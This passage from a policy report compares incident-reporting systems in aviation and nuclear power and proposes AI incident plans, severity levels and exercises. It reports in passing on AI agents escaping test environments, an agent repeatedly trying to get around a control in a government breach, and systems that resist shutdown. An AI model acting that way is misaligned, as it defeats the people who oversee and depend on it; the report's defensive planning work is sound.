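Many countries miss the deadline for final reports. *Driving Safety*, a paper that IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA submitted to the United Nations agency in July 2025 on behalf of airlines, aircraft makers and pilots, found that only 57% of 269 accidents from 2018 to 2023 had led to a final report. In its later safety report for 2025, IATA put the share at 63% of 203 accidents from 2019 to 2023. About 75 of those accidents still had no final report, although all were well past the 12-month target. The higher percentage does not prove that investigators have become faster, because the second count leaves out 2018 and gave them longer to finish.

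Some countries lack the money or expertise to investigate air accidents. In others, the investigators report to a transport ministry or aviation regulator whose own conduct they may need to examine. A country reviewing an AI incident could face both problems, particularly if the agency that missed the warning also writes the review. The pilots' federation IFALPA says in *Publication of Final Reports* (2025) that a progress statement is never an acceptable substitute for a full report.

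Replies to recommendations have a better record, at least at EASA, which issued 55 final replies in 2024. It accepted the recommended action in 26 of them and partly agreed but chose a different remedy in another 18, so by its own count it took corrective action in 80% of cases. It rejected nine recommendations and considered two outside its responsibility. The investigators who had made the recommendations were less satisfied. Of the 35 replies they had assessed by the end of the year, they judged 17 adequate, eight partly adequate and ten inadequate. They had not assessed the other 20, although EU law gives them 60 days to do so. A government may also be too generous when it grades its own response to an AI warning, so the sender should grade it as well.

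In 2025, EASA received 39 recommendations and sent 31 final replies, according to AIN's *EASA* (2026), so the number of open recommendations probably grew by about eight, after falling by about 15 the year before.

A recommendation can stay open for many years. After a helicopter accident in August 2014, Austrian investigators recommended that pilots practise handling a dangerous loss of tail-rotor control in simulators. EASA received the recommendation in March 2017. In November 2024 it was still open, and EASA expected to decide on new simulator requirements in the second quarter of 2026. AI developers release new models every few months, so if a lesson about a model took as long to act on, few people would still be using that model. But a developer can change its model without waiting for a regulator to rewrite the rules for a whole industry.

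### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no established system for passing the warning to TWA's.

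Since 1976 NASA, the American space agency, has run a confidential reporting system to close this gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe their near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. People can report to NASA fairly freely because it has no power to punish them. The reports cannot be used to measure how often a mistake happens, because nobody knows how many people stay silent.

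An AI version of NASA's reporting system could take reports from engineers who see an agent repeatedly try to get around a control, as OpenAI's agent did at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A neutral body could describe the behaviour to other developers and governments without naming the company. It would have more trouble hiding the source than NASA does, because only a few companies build the most capable models and a description of the agent's tools might identify the company.

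### The nuclear operating-experience system

The nuclear industry has a system for sharing lessons that is separate from its treaty on urgent notification. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) created the International Reporting System for Operating Experience in 1978, and the IAEA joined in 1983. In each of the 35 member countries, a national coordinator decides which power plant events, including near misses, other countries could learn from. Reporting is voluntary. If the information is urgent, the coordinator can send a short preliminary report within a month. The main report gives the causes, corrective steps and lessons.

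NEA and IAEA's database of nuclear power plant events held more than 4,300 reports when they published *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020), and countries were adding about 80 a year. Users receive an email about each new report and can search for similar events. The public has no access, which the agencies think encourages plants to be open about what went wrong. The coordinators also meet to question one another. At a meeting near Paris in autumn 2025, national representatives gave more than 20 presentations on recent events, according to NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025).

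Plants still repeat mistakes that others have reported. Experts reviewed the 246 reports from 2015 to 2017 and found events similar to those of earlier years, which suggested that plants had not always applied past lessons. NEA (2019) says that almost all the significant events reported at international meetings had happened before in some form. The trade publication NS Energy attributes recurring events to weak feedback systems, citing studies by a European clearinghouse for nuclear experience.

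This evidence shows that a well-run database is not enough. Somebody at each plant has to change a procedure or a piece of equipment, and somebody else has to check that the change worked. The evidence does not show how often the learning loop fails, because most successes go unrecorded. When staff at a plant read a foreign report and avoid the same accident, no event enters the database.

### One flaw in two countries

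Suppose hospitals in countries A and B use the same appointment software. A supplier in country A sells it, and an AI developer's coding model wrote the part that shows patients their letters. That part does not check who is requesting a letter, so a patient who changes a number in the web address can read somebody else's.

Country A's cyber response team confirms the flaw at 8.30 on a Monday morning. Times in the table are in UTC, and that Monday is day 1.

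| Time | Sender and recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | A to the supplier and the developer | The affected version, 4.2, the steps that reveal the flaw on a test system, and a request for a fix |
| Monday, 09:20 | A to B | The product and version, what an intruder could read, no known attacks, and advice to switch off letters for now |
| Monday, 09:45 | B to A | Acknowledgement from a named duty officer, with a case number and a promise to write again by 14:00 |
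| Monday, 13:40 | B to A | B's hospitals run version 4.1. Is it affected, and how would misuse appear in the logs? |
| Monday, 14:30 | A to B | The supplier says yes. Look for one account opening many letters in numerical order |
| Monday, 18:00 | B to A | All hospitals have switched off letters. The last 60 days of logs show no misuse |
| Tuesday, 16:00 | Developer to A, which forwards it to B | The model left out the check in 60 of 200 similar tasks. Here is a pattern to search for in other software |
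| Wednesday, 11:00 | Supplier to A and B | A digitally signed fix, and a harmless test that shows whether it works |
| Wednesday, 15:00 | B to A and the supplier | The fix fails the test on version 4.1 |
| Thursday, 10:00 | Supplier to A and B | A second fix |
| Thursday, 14:00 | B to A and the supplier | Version 4.1 passes the test, and installation has begun |
| Day 11 | B to A | 36 of 40 hospitals have installed and tested the fix |
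| Day 18 | B to A | All 40 have done so, and B closes the case |
| Day 30 | A and B, jointly | A preliminary review with four recommendations |
| Day 90 | Recipients of the recommendations to A and B | Replies due |

The first message to B leaves out how to exploit the flaw, because B can switch off the letters without knowing the method. The supplier needs the method and gets it privately, as in ordinary coordinated disclosure. B acknowledged the message in only 25 minutes because the duty officer could reply before finding out whether B had the software.

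Without the test on Wednesday, B's hospitals would probably have installed the first fix and switched the letters back on, leaving patients exposed. Country A had tried the fix only on version 4.2, where it worked, so the supplier learned about the failure from B.

The developer's main contribution is to find out how widespread the problem is. If its model omits the check in 60 of 200 attempts (30%), other customers have probably received similar code. Both governments can then search for the same pattern in software unrelated to hospitals.

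The review recommends that A name every affected version in its first message, that B keep a list of the software its hospitals run, and that the supplier test fixes on every version still in use. It also recommends that the developer train its model to ask who may see a record before writing code that displays it. By day 90 three of the four have answered. A has changed its message form. The supplier refuses to test old versions, saying it will move all customers to version 4.2 within the year. The developer has changed the model, and the check is now missing in eight of 200 tasks, or 4%. A repeats the test with its own tasks, in case the developer has improved the model only on the original ones, and finds a similar rate. B has not replied, so A asks it for a status report.

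### Measures of performance

Two governments can judge an exchange like this with a few simple measures, if they agree on the definitions beforehand.

| Measure | Definition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | From the first message to a reply by a person, not an automatic one | 25 minutes |
| Time to a working fix | From the first message until the recipient's own test succeeds | 3 days, 4 hours and 40 minutes |
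| Share patched | Installations repaired and tested ÷ all known installations | 36 ÷ 40 = 90% on day 11 |
| Share of recommendations answered | Replies within 90 days that give an action or a reason for refusing ÷ recommendations sent | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
| Share carried out | Recommendations whose completion another party has confirmed ÷ recommendations sent | 2 ÷ 4 = 50%, if B confirms A's new form |

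Missing replies can distort these figures. Suppose A warned 50 countries, 30 replied, and 27 of those had finished their repairs. Then 90% of the countries that replied (27 ÷ 30) have patched, but A can confirm repairs in only 54% of the countries it warned (27 ÷ 50). A should publish both percentages, because the countries that didn't reply may well be the ones in most trouble.

The number of incidents a country reports is a poor measure of safety. The NEA and IAEA warn that a rise or fall in reports to the nuclear reporting system does not indicate a change in safety. Ranking governments by how few AI incidents they report would reward those that hide them.

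France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, publishes a simple table that governments could copy. *Recommandations 2025* lists each recommendation, its recipient, and the dates it was sent and answered. It also shows whether discussions are continuing or the BEA has closed the file with an adequate or inadequate response. A public version for AI could omit the technical details and still show who had failed to answer.

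### What a reply reveals

On day 11, B told A that four of its hospitals were still exposed. That information could help a rival government, or criminals if the message leaked. A cautious government would therefore prefer to say nothing until it had secured the hospitals.

The danger depends partly on what A can find out on its own. A already knows the flaw and can often scan the internet for unrepaired websites, so B's reply about a public booking system adds little. A reply about control equipment inside a power station, which outsiders cannot scan, would reveal much more. B could then send only an acknowledgement, a statement on whether the fix works and, at the end, a notice that repairs are complete, none of which reveals where the equipment is. A could not then offer to help the slowest sites, which is a real loss between allies but probably acceptable between rivals.

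A neutral office could also collect the figures and publish only the total for all countries. This works if 20 countries take part, but if only A and B do, A can subtract its own figure from the total and learn B's.

### Candour and lawsuits

Companies may object that an honest review helps people sue them. In the example, the developer told two governments that its model had made a dangerous mistake in 30% of tests, and a patient's lawyer would want to quote that figure. The Frontier Model Forum argues that fear of legal liability quickly reduces the value of information sharing. A company that expected a lawsuit might well not run those 200 tests.

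Aviation deals with this by investigating causes separately from blame. EU law forbids safety investigators from apportioning blame or liability. American law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, but courts can still consider the investigators' factual reports.

As with early warnings, A and B could agree that their courts will not accept the review's conclusions as evidence against the supplier or the developer. Logs, code and internal emails would remain available as evidence. But a patient whose letters had leaked would need to hire an expert to repeat work the governments had already done. The agreement would also not bind courts in a third country, so a company with customers there might still ask its lawyers to edit what it told the reviewers.

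## Action plans and exercises

In the example of the flawed appointment software, country B's hospitals were able to switch off patients' letters within a working day because somebody had the authority to order it and the hospitals could manage without the letters for a while. An action plan settles, before a warning arrives, who can give such an order and which functions an organisation can temporarily do without.

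### What a plan settles in advance

An action plan needs several severity levels, each with its own steps, because a government cannot treat every stray agent as an emergency. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the leading companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), American guidance published that October, tells developers to set their own severity scores and leaves a shared scale to future work, so for now two companies could rate the same break-in differently.

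Each level also needs a named decision-maker and a deputy for when that person is unavailable. It helps to agree beforehand what they must be told. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, has given its staff a guide to what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). A version for AI incidents might cover whether the agent is still running, which services it has affected and who can stop it. Often only the developer will know. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, describes expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies, so the plan should include calling one of the developer's engineers early.

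Early steps should be easy to undo. Suppose a water company can disconnect its office network at a cost of 1 unit an hour, and an agent left inside would do damage worth 100. If six hours offline would prevent the damage, disconnecting is worthwhile when the chance p that the warning is right satisfies

p × 100 > 6, or p > 6%.

In the earlier illustration of false alarms, about one alert in 12 (8%) was real, which is barely enough to justify disconnecting. Replacing every server at a cost of 70 would require a warning that was at least 70% likely to be right. These invented figures show why a plan can call for a cheap, temporary step on weak evidence but should hold back expensive steps until the evidence is stronger.

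A deadline for a decision helps only if the plan sets a default action for when it passes. For example, the water company's plan could have the duty officer disconnect the network after 30 minutes unless the decision-maker has said otherwise.

Legal authority is harder to arrange. The recipient can disconnect its own systems, but it usually cannot order a foreign developer to stop an agent, and the developer's home government may also lack a clear power to do so. The October guidance recommends that American companies write shutdown policies and involve their executives more in decisions to pause or restart a project, but it is voluntary. Even a rule that would require American infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents was still awaiting White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

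When the US government wanted to suspend access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, it used export controls, which Congress did not design for emergencies. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system designed for AI incidents. Developers would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment and demand information about the cause. Because coordinating containment is a weaker power than ordering it, a plan should also name the law that officials would use if a company refused to cooperate.

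The plan should also specify who speaks to the public. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on best practices for service providers when communicating under pressure* (2026) links good communication during an outage to smaller operational effects and continued credibility. In the Medicare case, Australian staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first. Both governments and the company could agree to share their statements with each other an hour before publishing, and to name only confirmed causes.

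Finally, officials need a rule for when to lift containment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) points out that lifting it before removing the threat means starting the response over. An agent might have scheduled a task to run later or stolen a password that still works. A plan could require new passwords, a check of the logs on both sides and three days without suspicious activity. It should also make emergency measures lapse after a week unless the decision-maker renews them, since officials tend to keep restrictions that nobody has to justify.

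### A plan with three levels

The plan below is an example. Level 1 covers events that need only an informal warning between technical staff, and level 2 covers most of those that need a formal notice. Level 3 covers the failure of an essential service, or an agent that nobody can confirm has stopped. Each party's deadlines run from when it learns of the event.

| Level and party | First hour | First day | First week |
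|---|---|---|---|
| **1:** Developer | Stops the run and saves its logs | Warns the system's owner and its own government | Searches other runs for similar activity |
| **1:** Sender | Confirms that the run has stopped | Sends a heads-up to the recipient's cyber response team | Passes on what the developer's search found |
| **1:** Recipient | Acknowledges the message | Compares it with its own logs | Closes the case or raises the level |
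| **2:** Developer | Stops all runs with the same task and tools | Sends the owner a list of commands, files and credentials, marked preliminary | Corrects the list and tests new controls before restarting |
| **2:** Sender | Notifies the recipient's contact point and telephones the duty officer | Warns other countries whose systems appear in the logs | Sends the corrected account |
| **2:** Recipient | Names an incident lead and isolates the affected server | Changes passwords and tells its ministers | Publishes a short statement and restores the service after checks |
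| **3:** Developer | Cuts internet access for every agent that could be involved, and gives both governments an engineer's number | Sends instructions for spotting and blocking the agent | Keeps those agents offline until its government accepts the test results |
| **3:** Sender | Calls the contact point and a senior official, and orders a shutdown if the company refuses | Asks third countries to close any rented servers the agent uses | Agrees with the recipient on when to stand down |
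| **3:** Recipient | Moves the service to manual control or a backup | Tells the public which services are down and asks for help | Restores services in stages |

Either government could raise the level alone, but both would have to agree to lower it. The Medicare break-in would have been a level 2 event. Services Australia would have isolated the portal within an hour of reading the message, and ministers would have heard about the break-in the same day.

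The developer's first step at level 3, cutting off agents, is the most questionable. Hospitals and banks may depend on those agents, so a step that looks reversible to an engineer could seriously harm customers. Those customers need their own plans for working a few hours without AI, and the developer should know in advance which of them cannot wait that long.

### The American playbook

CISA published an AI security playbook in January 2025, after running two tabletop exercises. In a tabletop exercise, small groups talk through a scenario under time pressure. This format is much lighter than a technical exercise on a simulated network and also suits managers, according to *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026). According to CISA, participants in the first exercise, in June 2024, included Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Palantir. Scale AI,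 an American supplier of AI training data, hosted the second in San Francisco, where more than 90 experts from government and industry worked through a simulated attack on an AI system in the financial sector.

According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises included international participants and aimed to find out what government and companies could share and how they could work together. The playbook accordingly sets out what companies are asked to report voluntarily, how to mark it, and what CISA will do with it. It is more a guide to information sharing than an action plan. CISA can pass reports to foreign partners, but the playbook does not entitle foreign victims to be notified within a set time.

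CISA does not appear to have withdrawn the playbook, but there is little sign of active use. The unit behind it went from more than 100 contractors at one firm to 10 when a contract expired in July 2025, a source told Cybersecurity Dive. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, May 2026) reported that CISA had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left the year before, although its acting director planned to hire more than 300 people for essential roles. The White House then left CISA out of public discussions of its new AI task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). No public account of the 2026 agent breaches appears to credit the playbook with a role in the response.

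The playbook is also poorly suited to those breaches, because it mainly concerns attacks on AI systems. The October guidance, which CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and the renamed US AI institute, fills part of this gap. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Unlike the system in an ordinary cyber incident, the AI system here is the source rather than the target. The guidance also covers near misses. Its ten practices include technical controls, coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public.

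The definition excludes agents that an attacker has hijacked, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. This exclusion makes sense for assigning causes later, but in the first hour the developer may not know whether somebody hijacked its agent, so the early steps should be the same in both cases.

### The European and Chinese plans

The EU's plan for large cyber crises is the most international of the plans. EU governments adopted the current version, a non-binding recommendation, in June 2025. It applies to an incident that overwhelms one member state or has a significant impact on at least two. National response teams share technical details, a network of senior cyber officials called EU-CyCLONe coordinates the response, and ministers make the political decisions in the Council. An incident's effects determine whether the plan applies, so officials could use it before they knew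 whether AI was involved. The plan also calls for regular exercises and for cooperation with NATO. A government outside the EU and NATO would have to rely on its own contacts.

China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI security incidents, as Karson and Koh noted. Chinese emergency planning sorts events into four grades of severity, and higher levels of government handle the more serious ones. It also divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) found that leading AI developers' published safety policies match the prevention and monitoring phases, and it recommends that China make such policies compulsory. The state would then be largely responsible for response and recovery.

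| Plan | What sets it off | Role of foreign governments |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook | A voluntary report, mainly of an attack on an AI system | CISA may share information with them |
| American guidance of October 2026 | An agent acts outside its operator's controls | The affected parties may be abroad |
| EU plan for cyber crises | An incident too large for one member state, or significant for two | Central for EU members, looser for others |
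| China's emergency plan | Emergencies of many kinds, on four levels | Mainly domestic |

### Proposals for loss of control

The most drastic plans are for an AI system that nobody can control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, found that governments and companies had no clear threshold for treating such an event as an emergency. It recommends well-defined escalation procedures, regular training exercises and better coordination between countries, and warns that ordinary firewalls and malware detection may not be enough.

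Gruetzemacher goes further and sets out what responders would switch off. His framework covers only catastrophes in which regaining control is extremely costly, so it would not apply to the Medicare break-in. It distinguishes accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, from an AI system that deliberately resists control. For accidents, he proposes circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when share prices collapse. If a system resists, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had checked that the threat was gone.

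| Class | Accident | Resisting system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, despite catastrophic side effects |

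Several of these measures depend on other governments, yet Gruetzemacher leaves geopolitics out of the framework. He notes that responders would need either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". A government that cut off another country's data centres without warning could start the kind of conflict that the hotlines are meant to prevent, so class 2 is where governments most need to agree in advance.

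He also leaves out detection and verification, and argues that the response should work even if both are poor. This is reasonable for a circuit breaker that resets in minutes but dangerous for a national power cut, because most alarms about rare events are false. His best answer is to invest in food, medicine and power supplies that can survive a shutdown. Leaders would then have less to fear from acting on an uncertain warning, and the supplies would also help in other disasters.

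Governments can start preparing before they agree on a whole strategy. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) compared the capabilities governments would need in different AI crises under various strategies. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every strategy. The result is preliminary because it covers 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two ratings for each.

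### The Year 2000 problem

Governments have prepared together for a worldwide software failure once before. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 1 January 2000 as a date in 1900. Coordinators from more than 120 countries met at the United Nations in December 1998. Early the next year they set up the International Y2K Cooperation Center in Washington with World Bank funding.

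The centre had a small staff and no authority over anyone. It connected national coordinators, eventually from more than 170 countries, who exchanged repair methods, emergency plans and reports on which sectors were ready. They also reported on power, telephones and other services as the date changed in each country. Midnight reached New Zealand 18 hours before Washington, so countries further west had time to learn from any early failures. The centre closed within months of the date change.

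The United States and Russia each worried that a faulty screen might appear to show a missile attack. From late December 1999 to mid-January 2000, about 20 Russian officers joined American officers at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado to watch American early-warning data, with a telephone line to Moscow. The United States supplied the building and equipment. American sensors detected three short-range missiles that Russian forces fired in Chechnya, and nobody mistook them for a wider attack.

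Russia broke off cooperation on the year 2000 date problem in 1999 to protest NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but returned before the deadline. In June 2000 the US and Russian presidents agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow for sharing missile launch data, but it never opened. The fixed deadline seems to have brought Russia back in 1999, whereas the dates of AI incidents aren't known in advance.

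Both centres cost little compared with the repairs, which were officially estimated at about $100 billion in the United States alone. Little went wrong at midnight. The Pentagon lost the use of some spy satellites for a few hours, reportedly because of a faulty repair. A worse error in Sheffield, England, went unnoticed until May. A hospital computer had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and given more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

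People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money was wasted, because countries and small businesses that did little also had few problems. For many systems, he argued, it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the repairs, replies that the night was quiet because engineers had found and corrected serious faults beforehand.

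The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks, because those that started late often relied less on computers and could use repairs that software makers had already written for customers elsewhere. But the faults that engineers found do not justify the whole cost either, since many would have caused only a wrong date on a printout. Repairs to power, banking and hospital systems were probably worth the money, while many others probably were not. Nobody can say how much harm the cooperation centre prevented, but it shows that governments, including rivals, will share information about their weaknesses when they face the same fault and nobody is to blame for it. They may be less open about an AI incident, which is usually linked to a particular company and country.

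### What exercises show

International cyber exercises are now common, and some include AI. In 2025 the annual drill of APCERT, an association of cyber response teams in Asia and the Pacific, used a scenario that combined ransomware with generative AI. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia ran Locked Shields the same year, with nearly 4,000 participants from 41 countries. Multinational teams defended a fictional country's networks against live attacks and handled legal questions and the media. The organisers announced which teams did best but published little about what failed, so other governments could learn few lessons from the exercise.

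In games that RAND described in 2025, players acted as senior American officials responding to deadly cyberattacks that involved AI agents. They struggled most to work out who was responsible, which mattered because a response suited to a hostile state could be wrong for an AI system that had escaped control. However, the designers wrote every side of the scenario and no foreign government took part, so the games did not test communication between governments.

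A cheaper exercise is to test a plan on paper against past incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of criteria for involving other countries against ten cases. Under these criteria, five cases called for international coordination and two for an alert. The criteria excluded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a case in which somebody had failed to pass on a credible warning. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, but poorly for harm that built up slowly. Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria and chose the cases themselves, so an outsider might have found more gaps.

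Exercises are good at exposing practical faults, such as a dead telephone number, a form with no space for the software version or a duty officer who may not disconnect anything. One exercise will miss many of them. If a fault shows up in one scenario out of five, the chance that n different scenarios reveal it is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

or 20% for one scenario, 49% for three and 89% for ten. Ten short exercises on paper will therefore often find more faults than one large and expensive one, although only a technical exercise can show whether staff are able to remove an agent from a network.

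Exercises are a limited guide to how governments would behave in a real dispute. Participants know that nobody will lose an election or a lawsuit because of an exercise, so they share facts that they might otherwise hide. Organisers also tell them when to be at their desks, a problem that unannounced tests at night solve. The only good way to learn what governments would hide is to watch how they handle small real incidents.

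Scenario writers can also only test what they have imagined, and before 2026 few would have imagined anything like the Medicare break-in. After each real incident, the governments involved could remove the secrets and share the case with other governments as an exercise script. An exercise could, for example, send officials OpenAI's email of 10 September at three in the morning and measure how long it takes to reach someone in charge.
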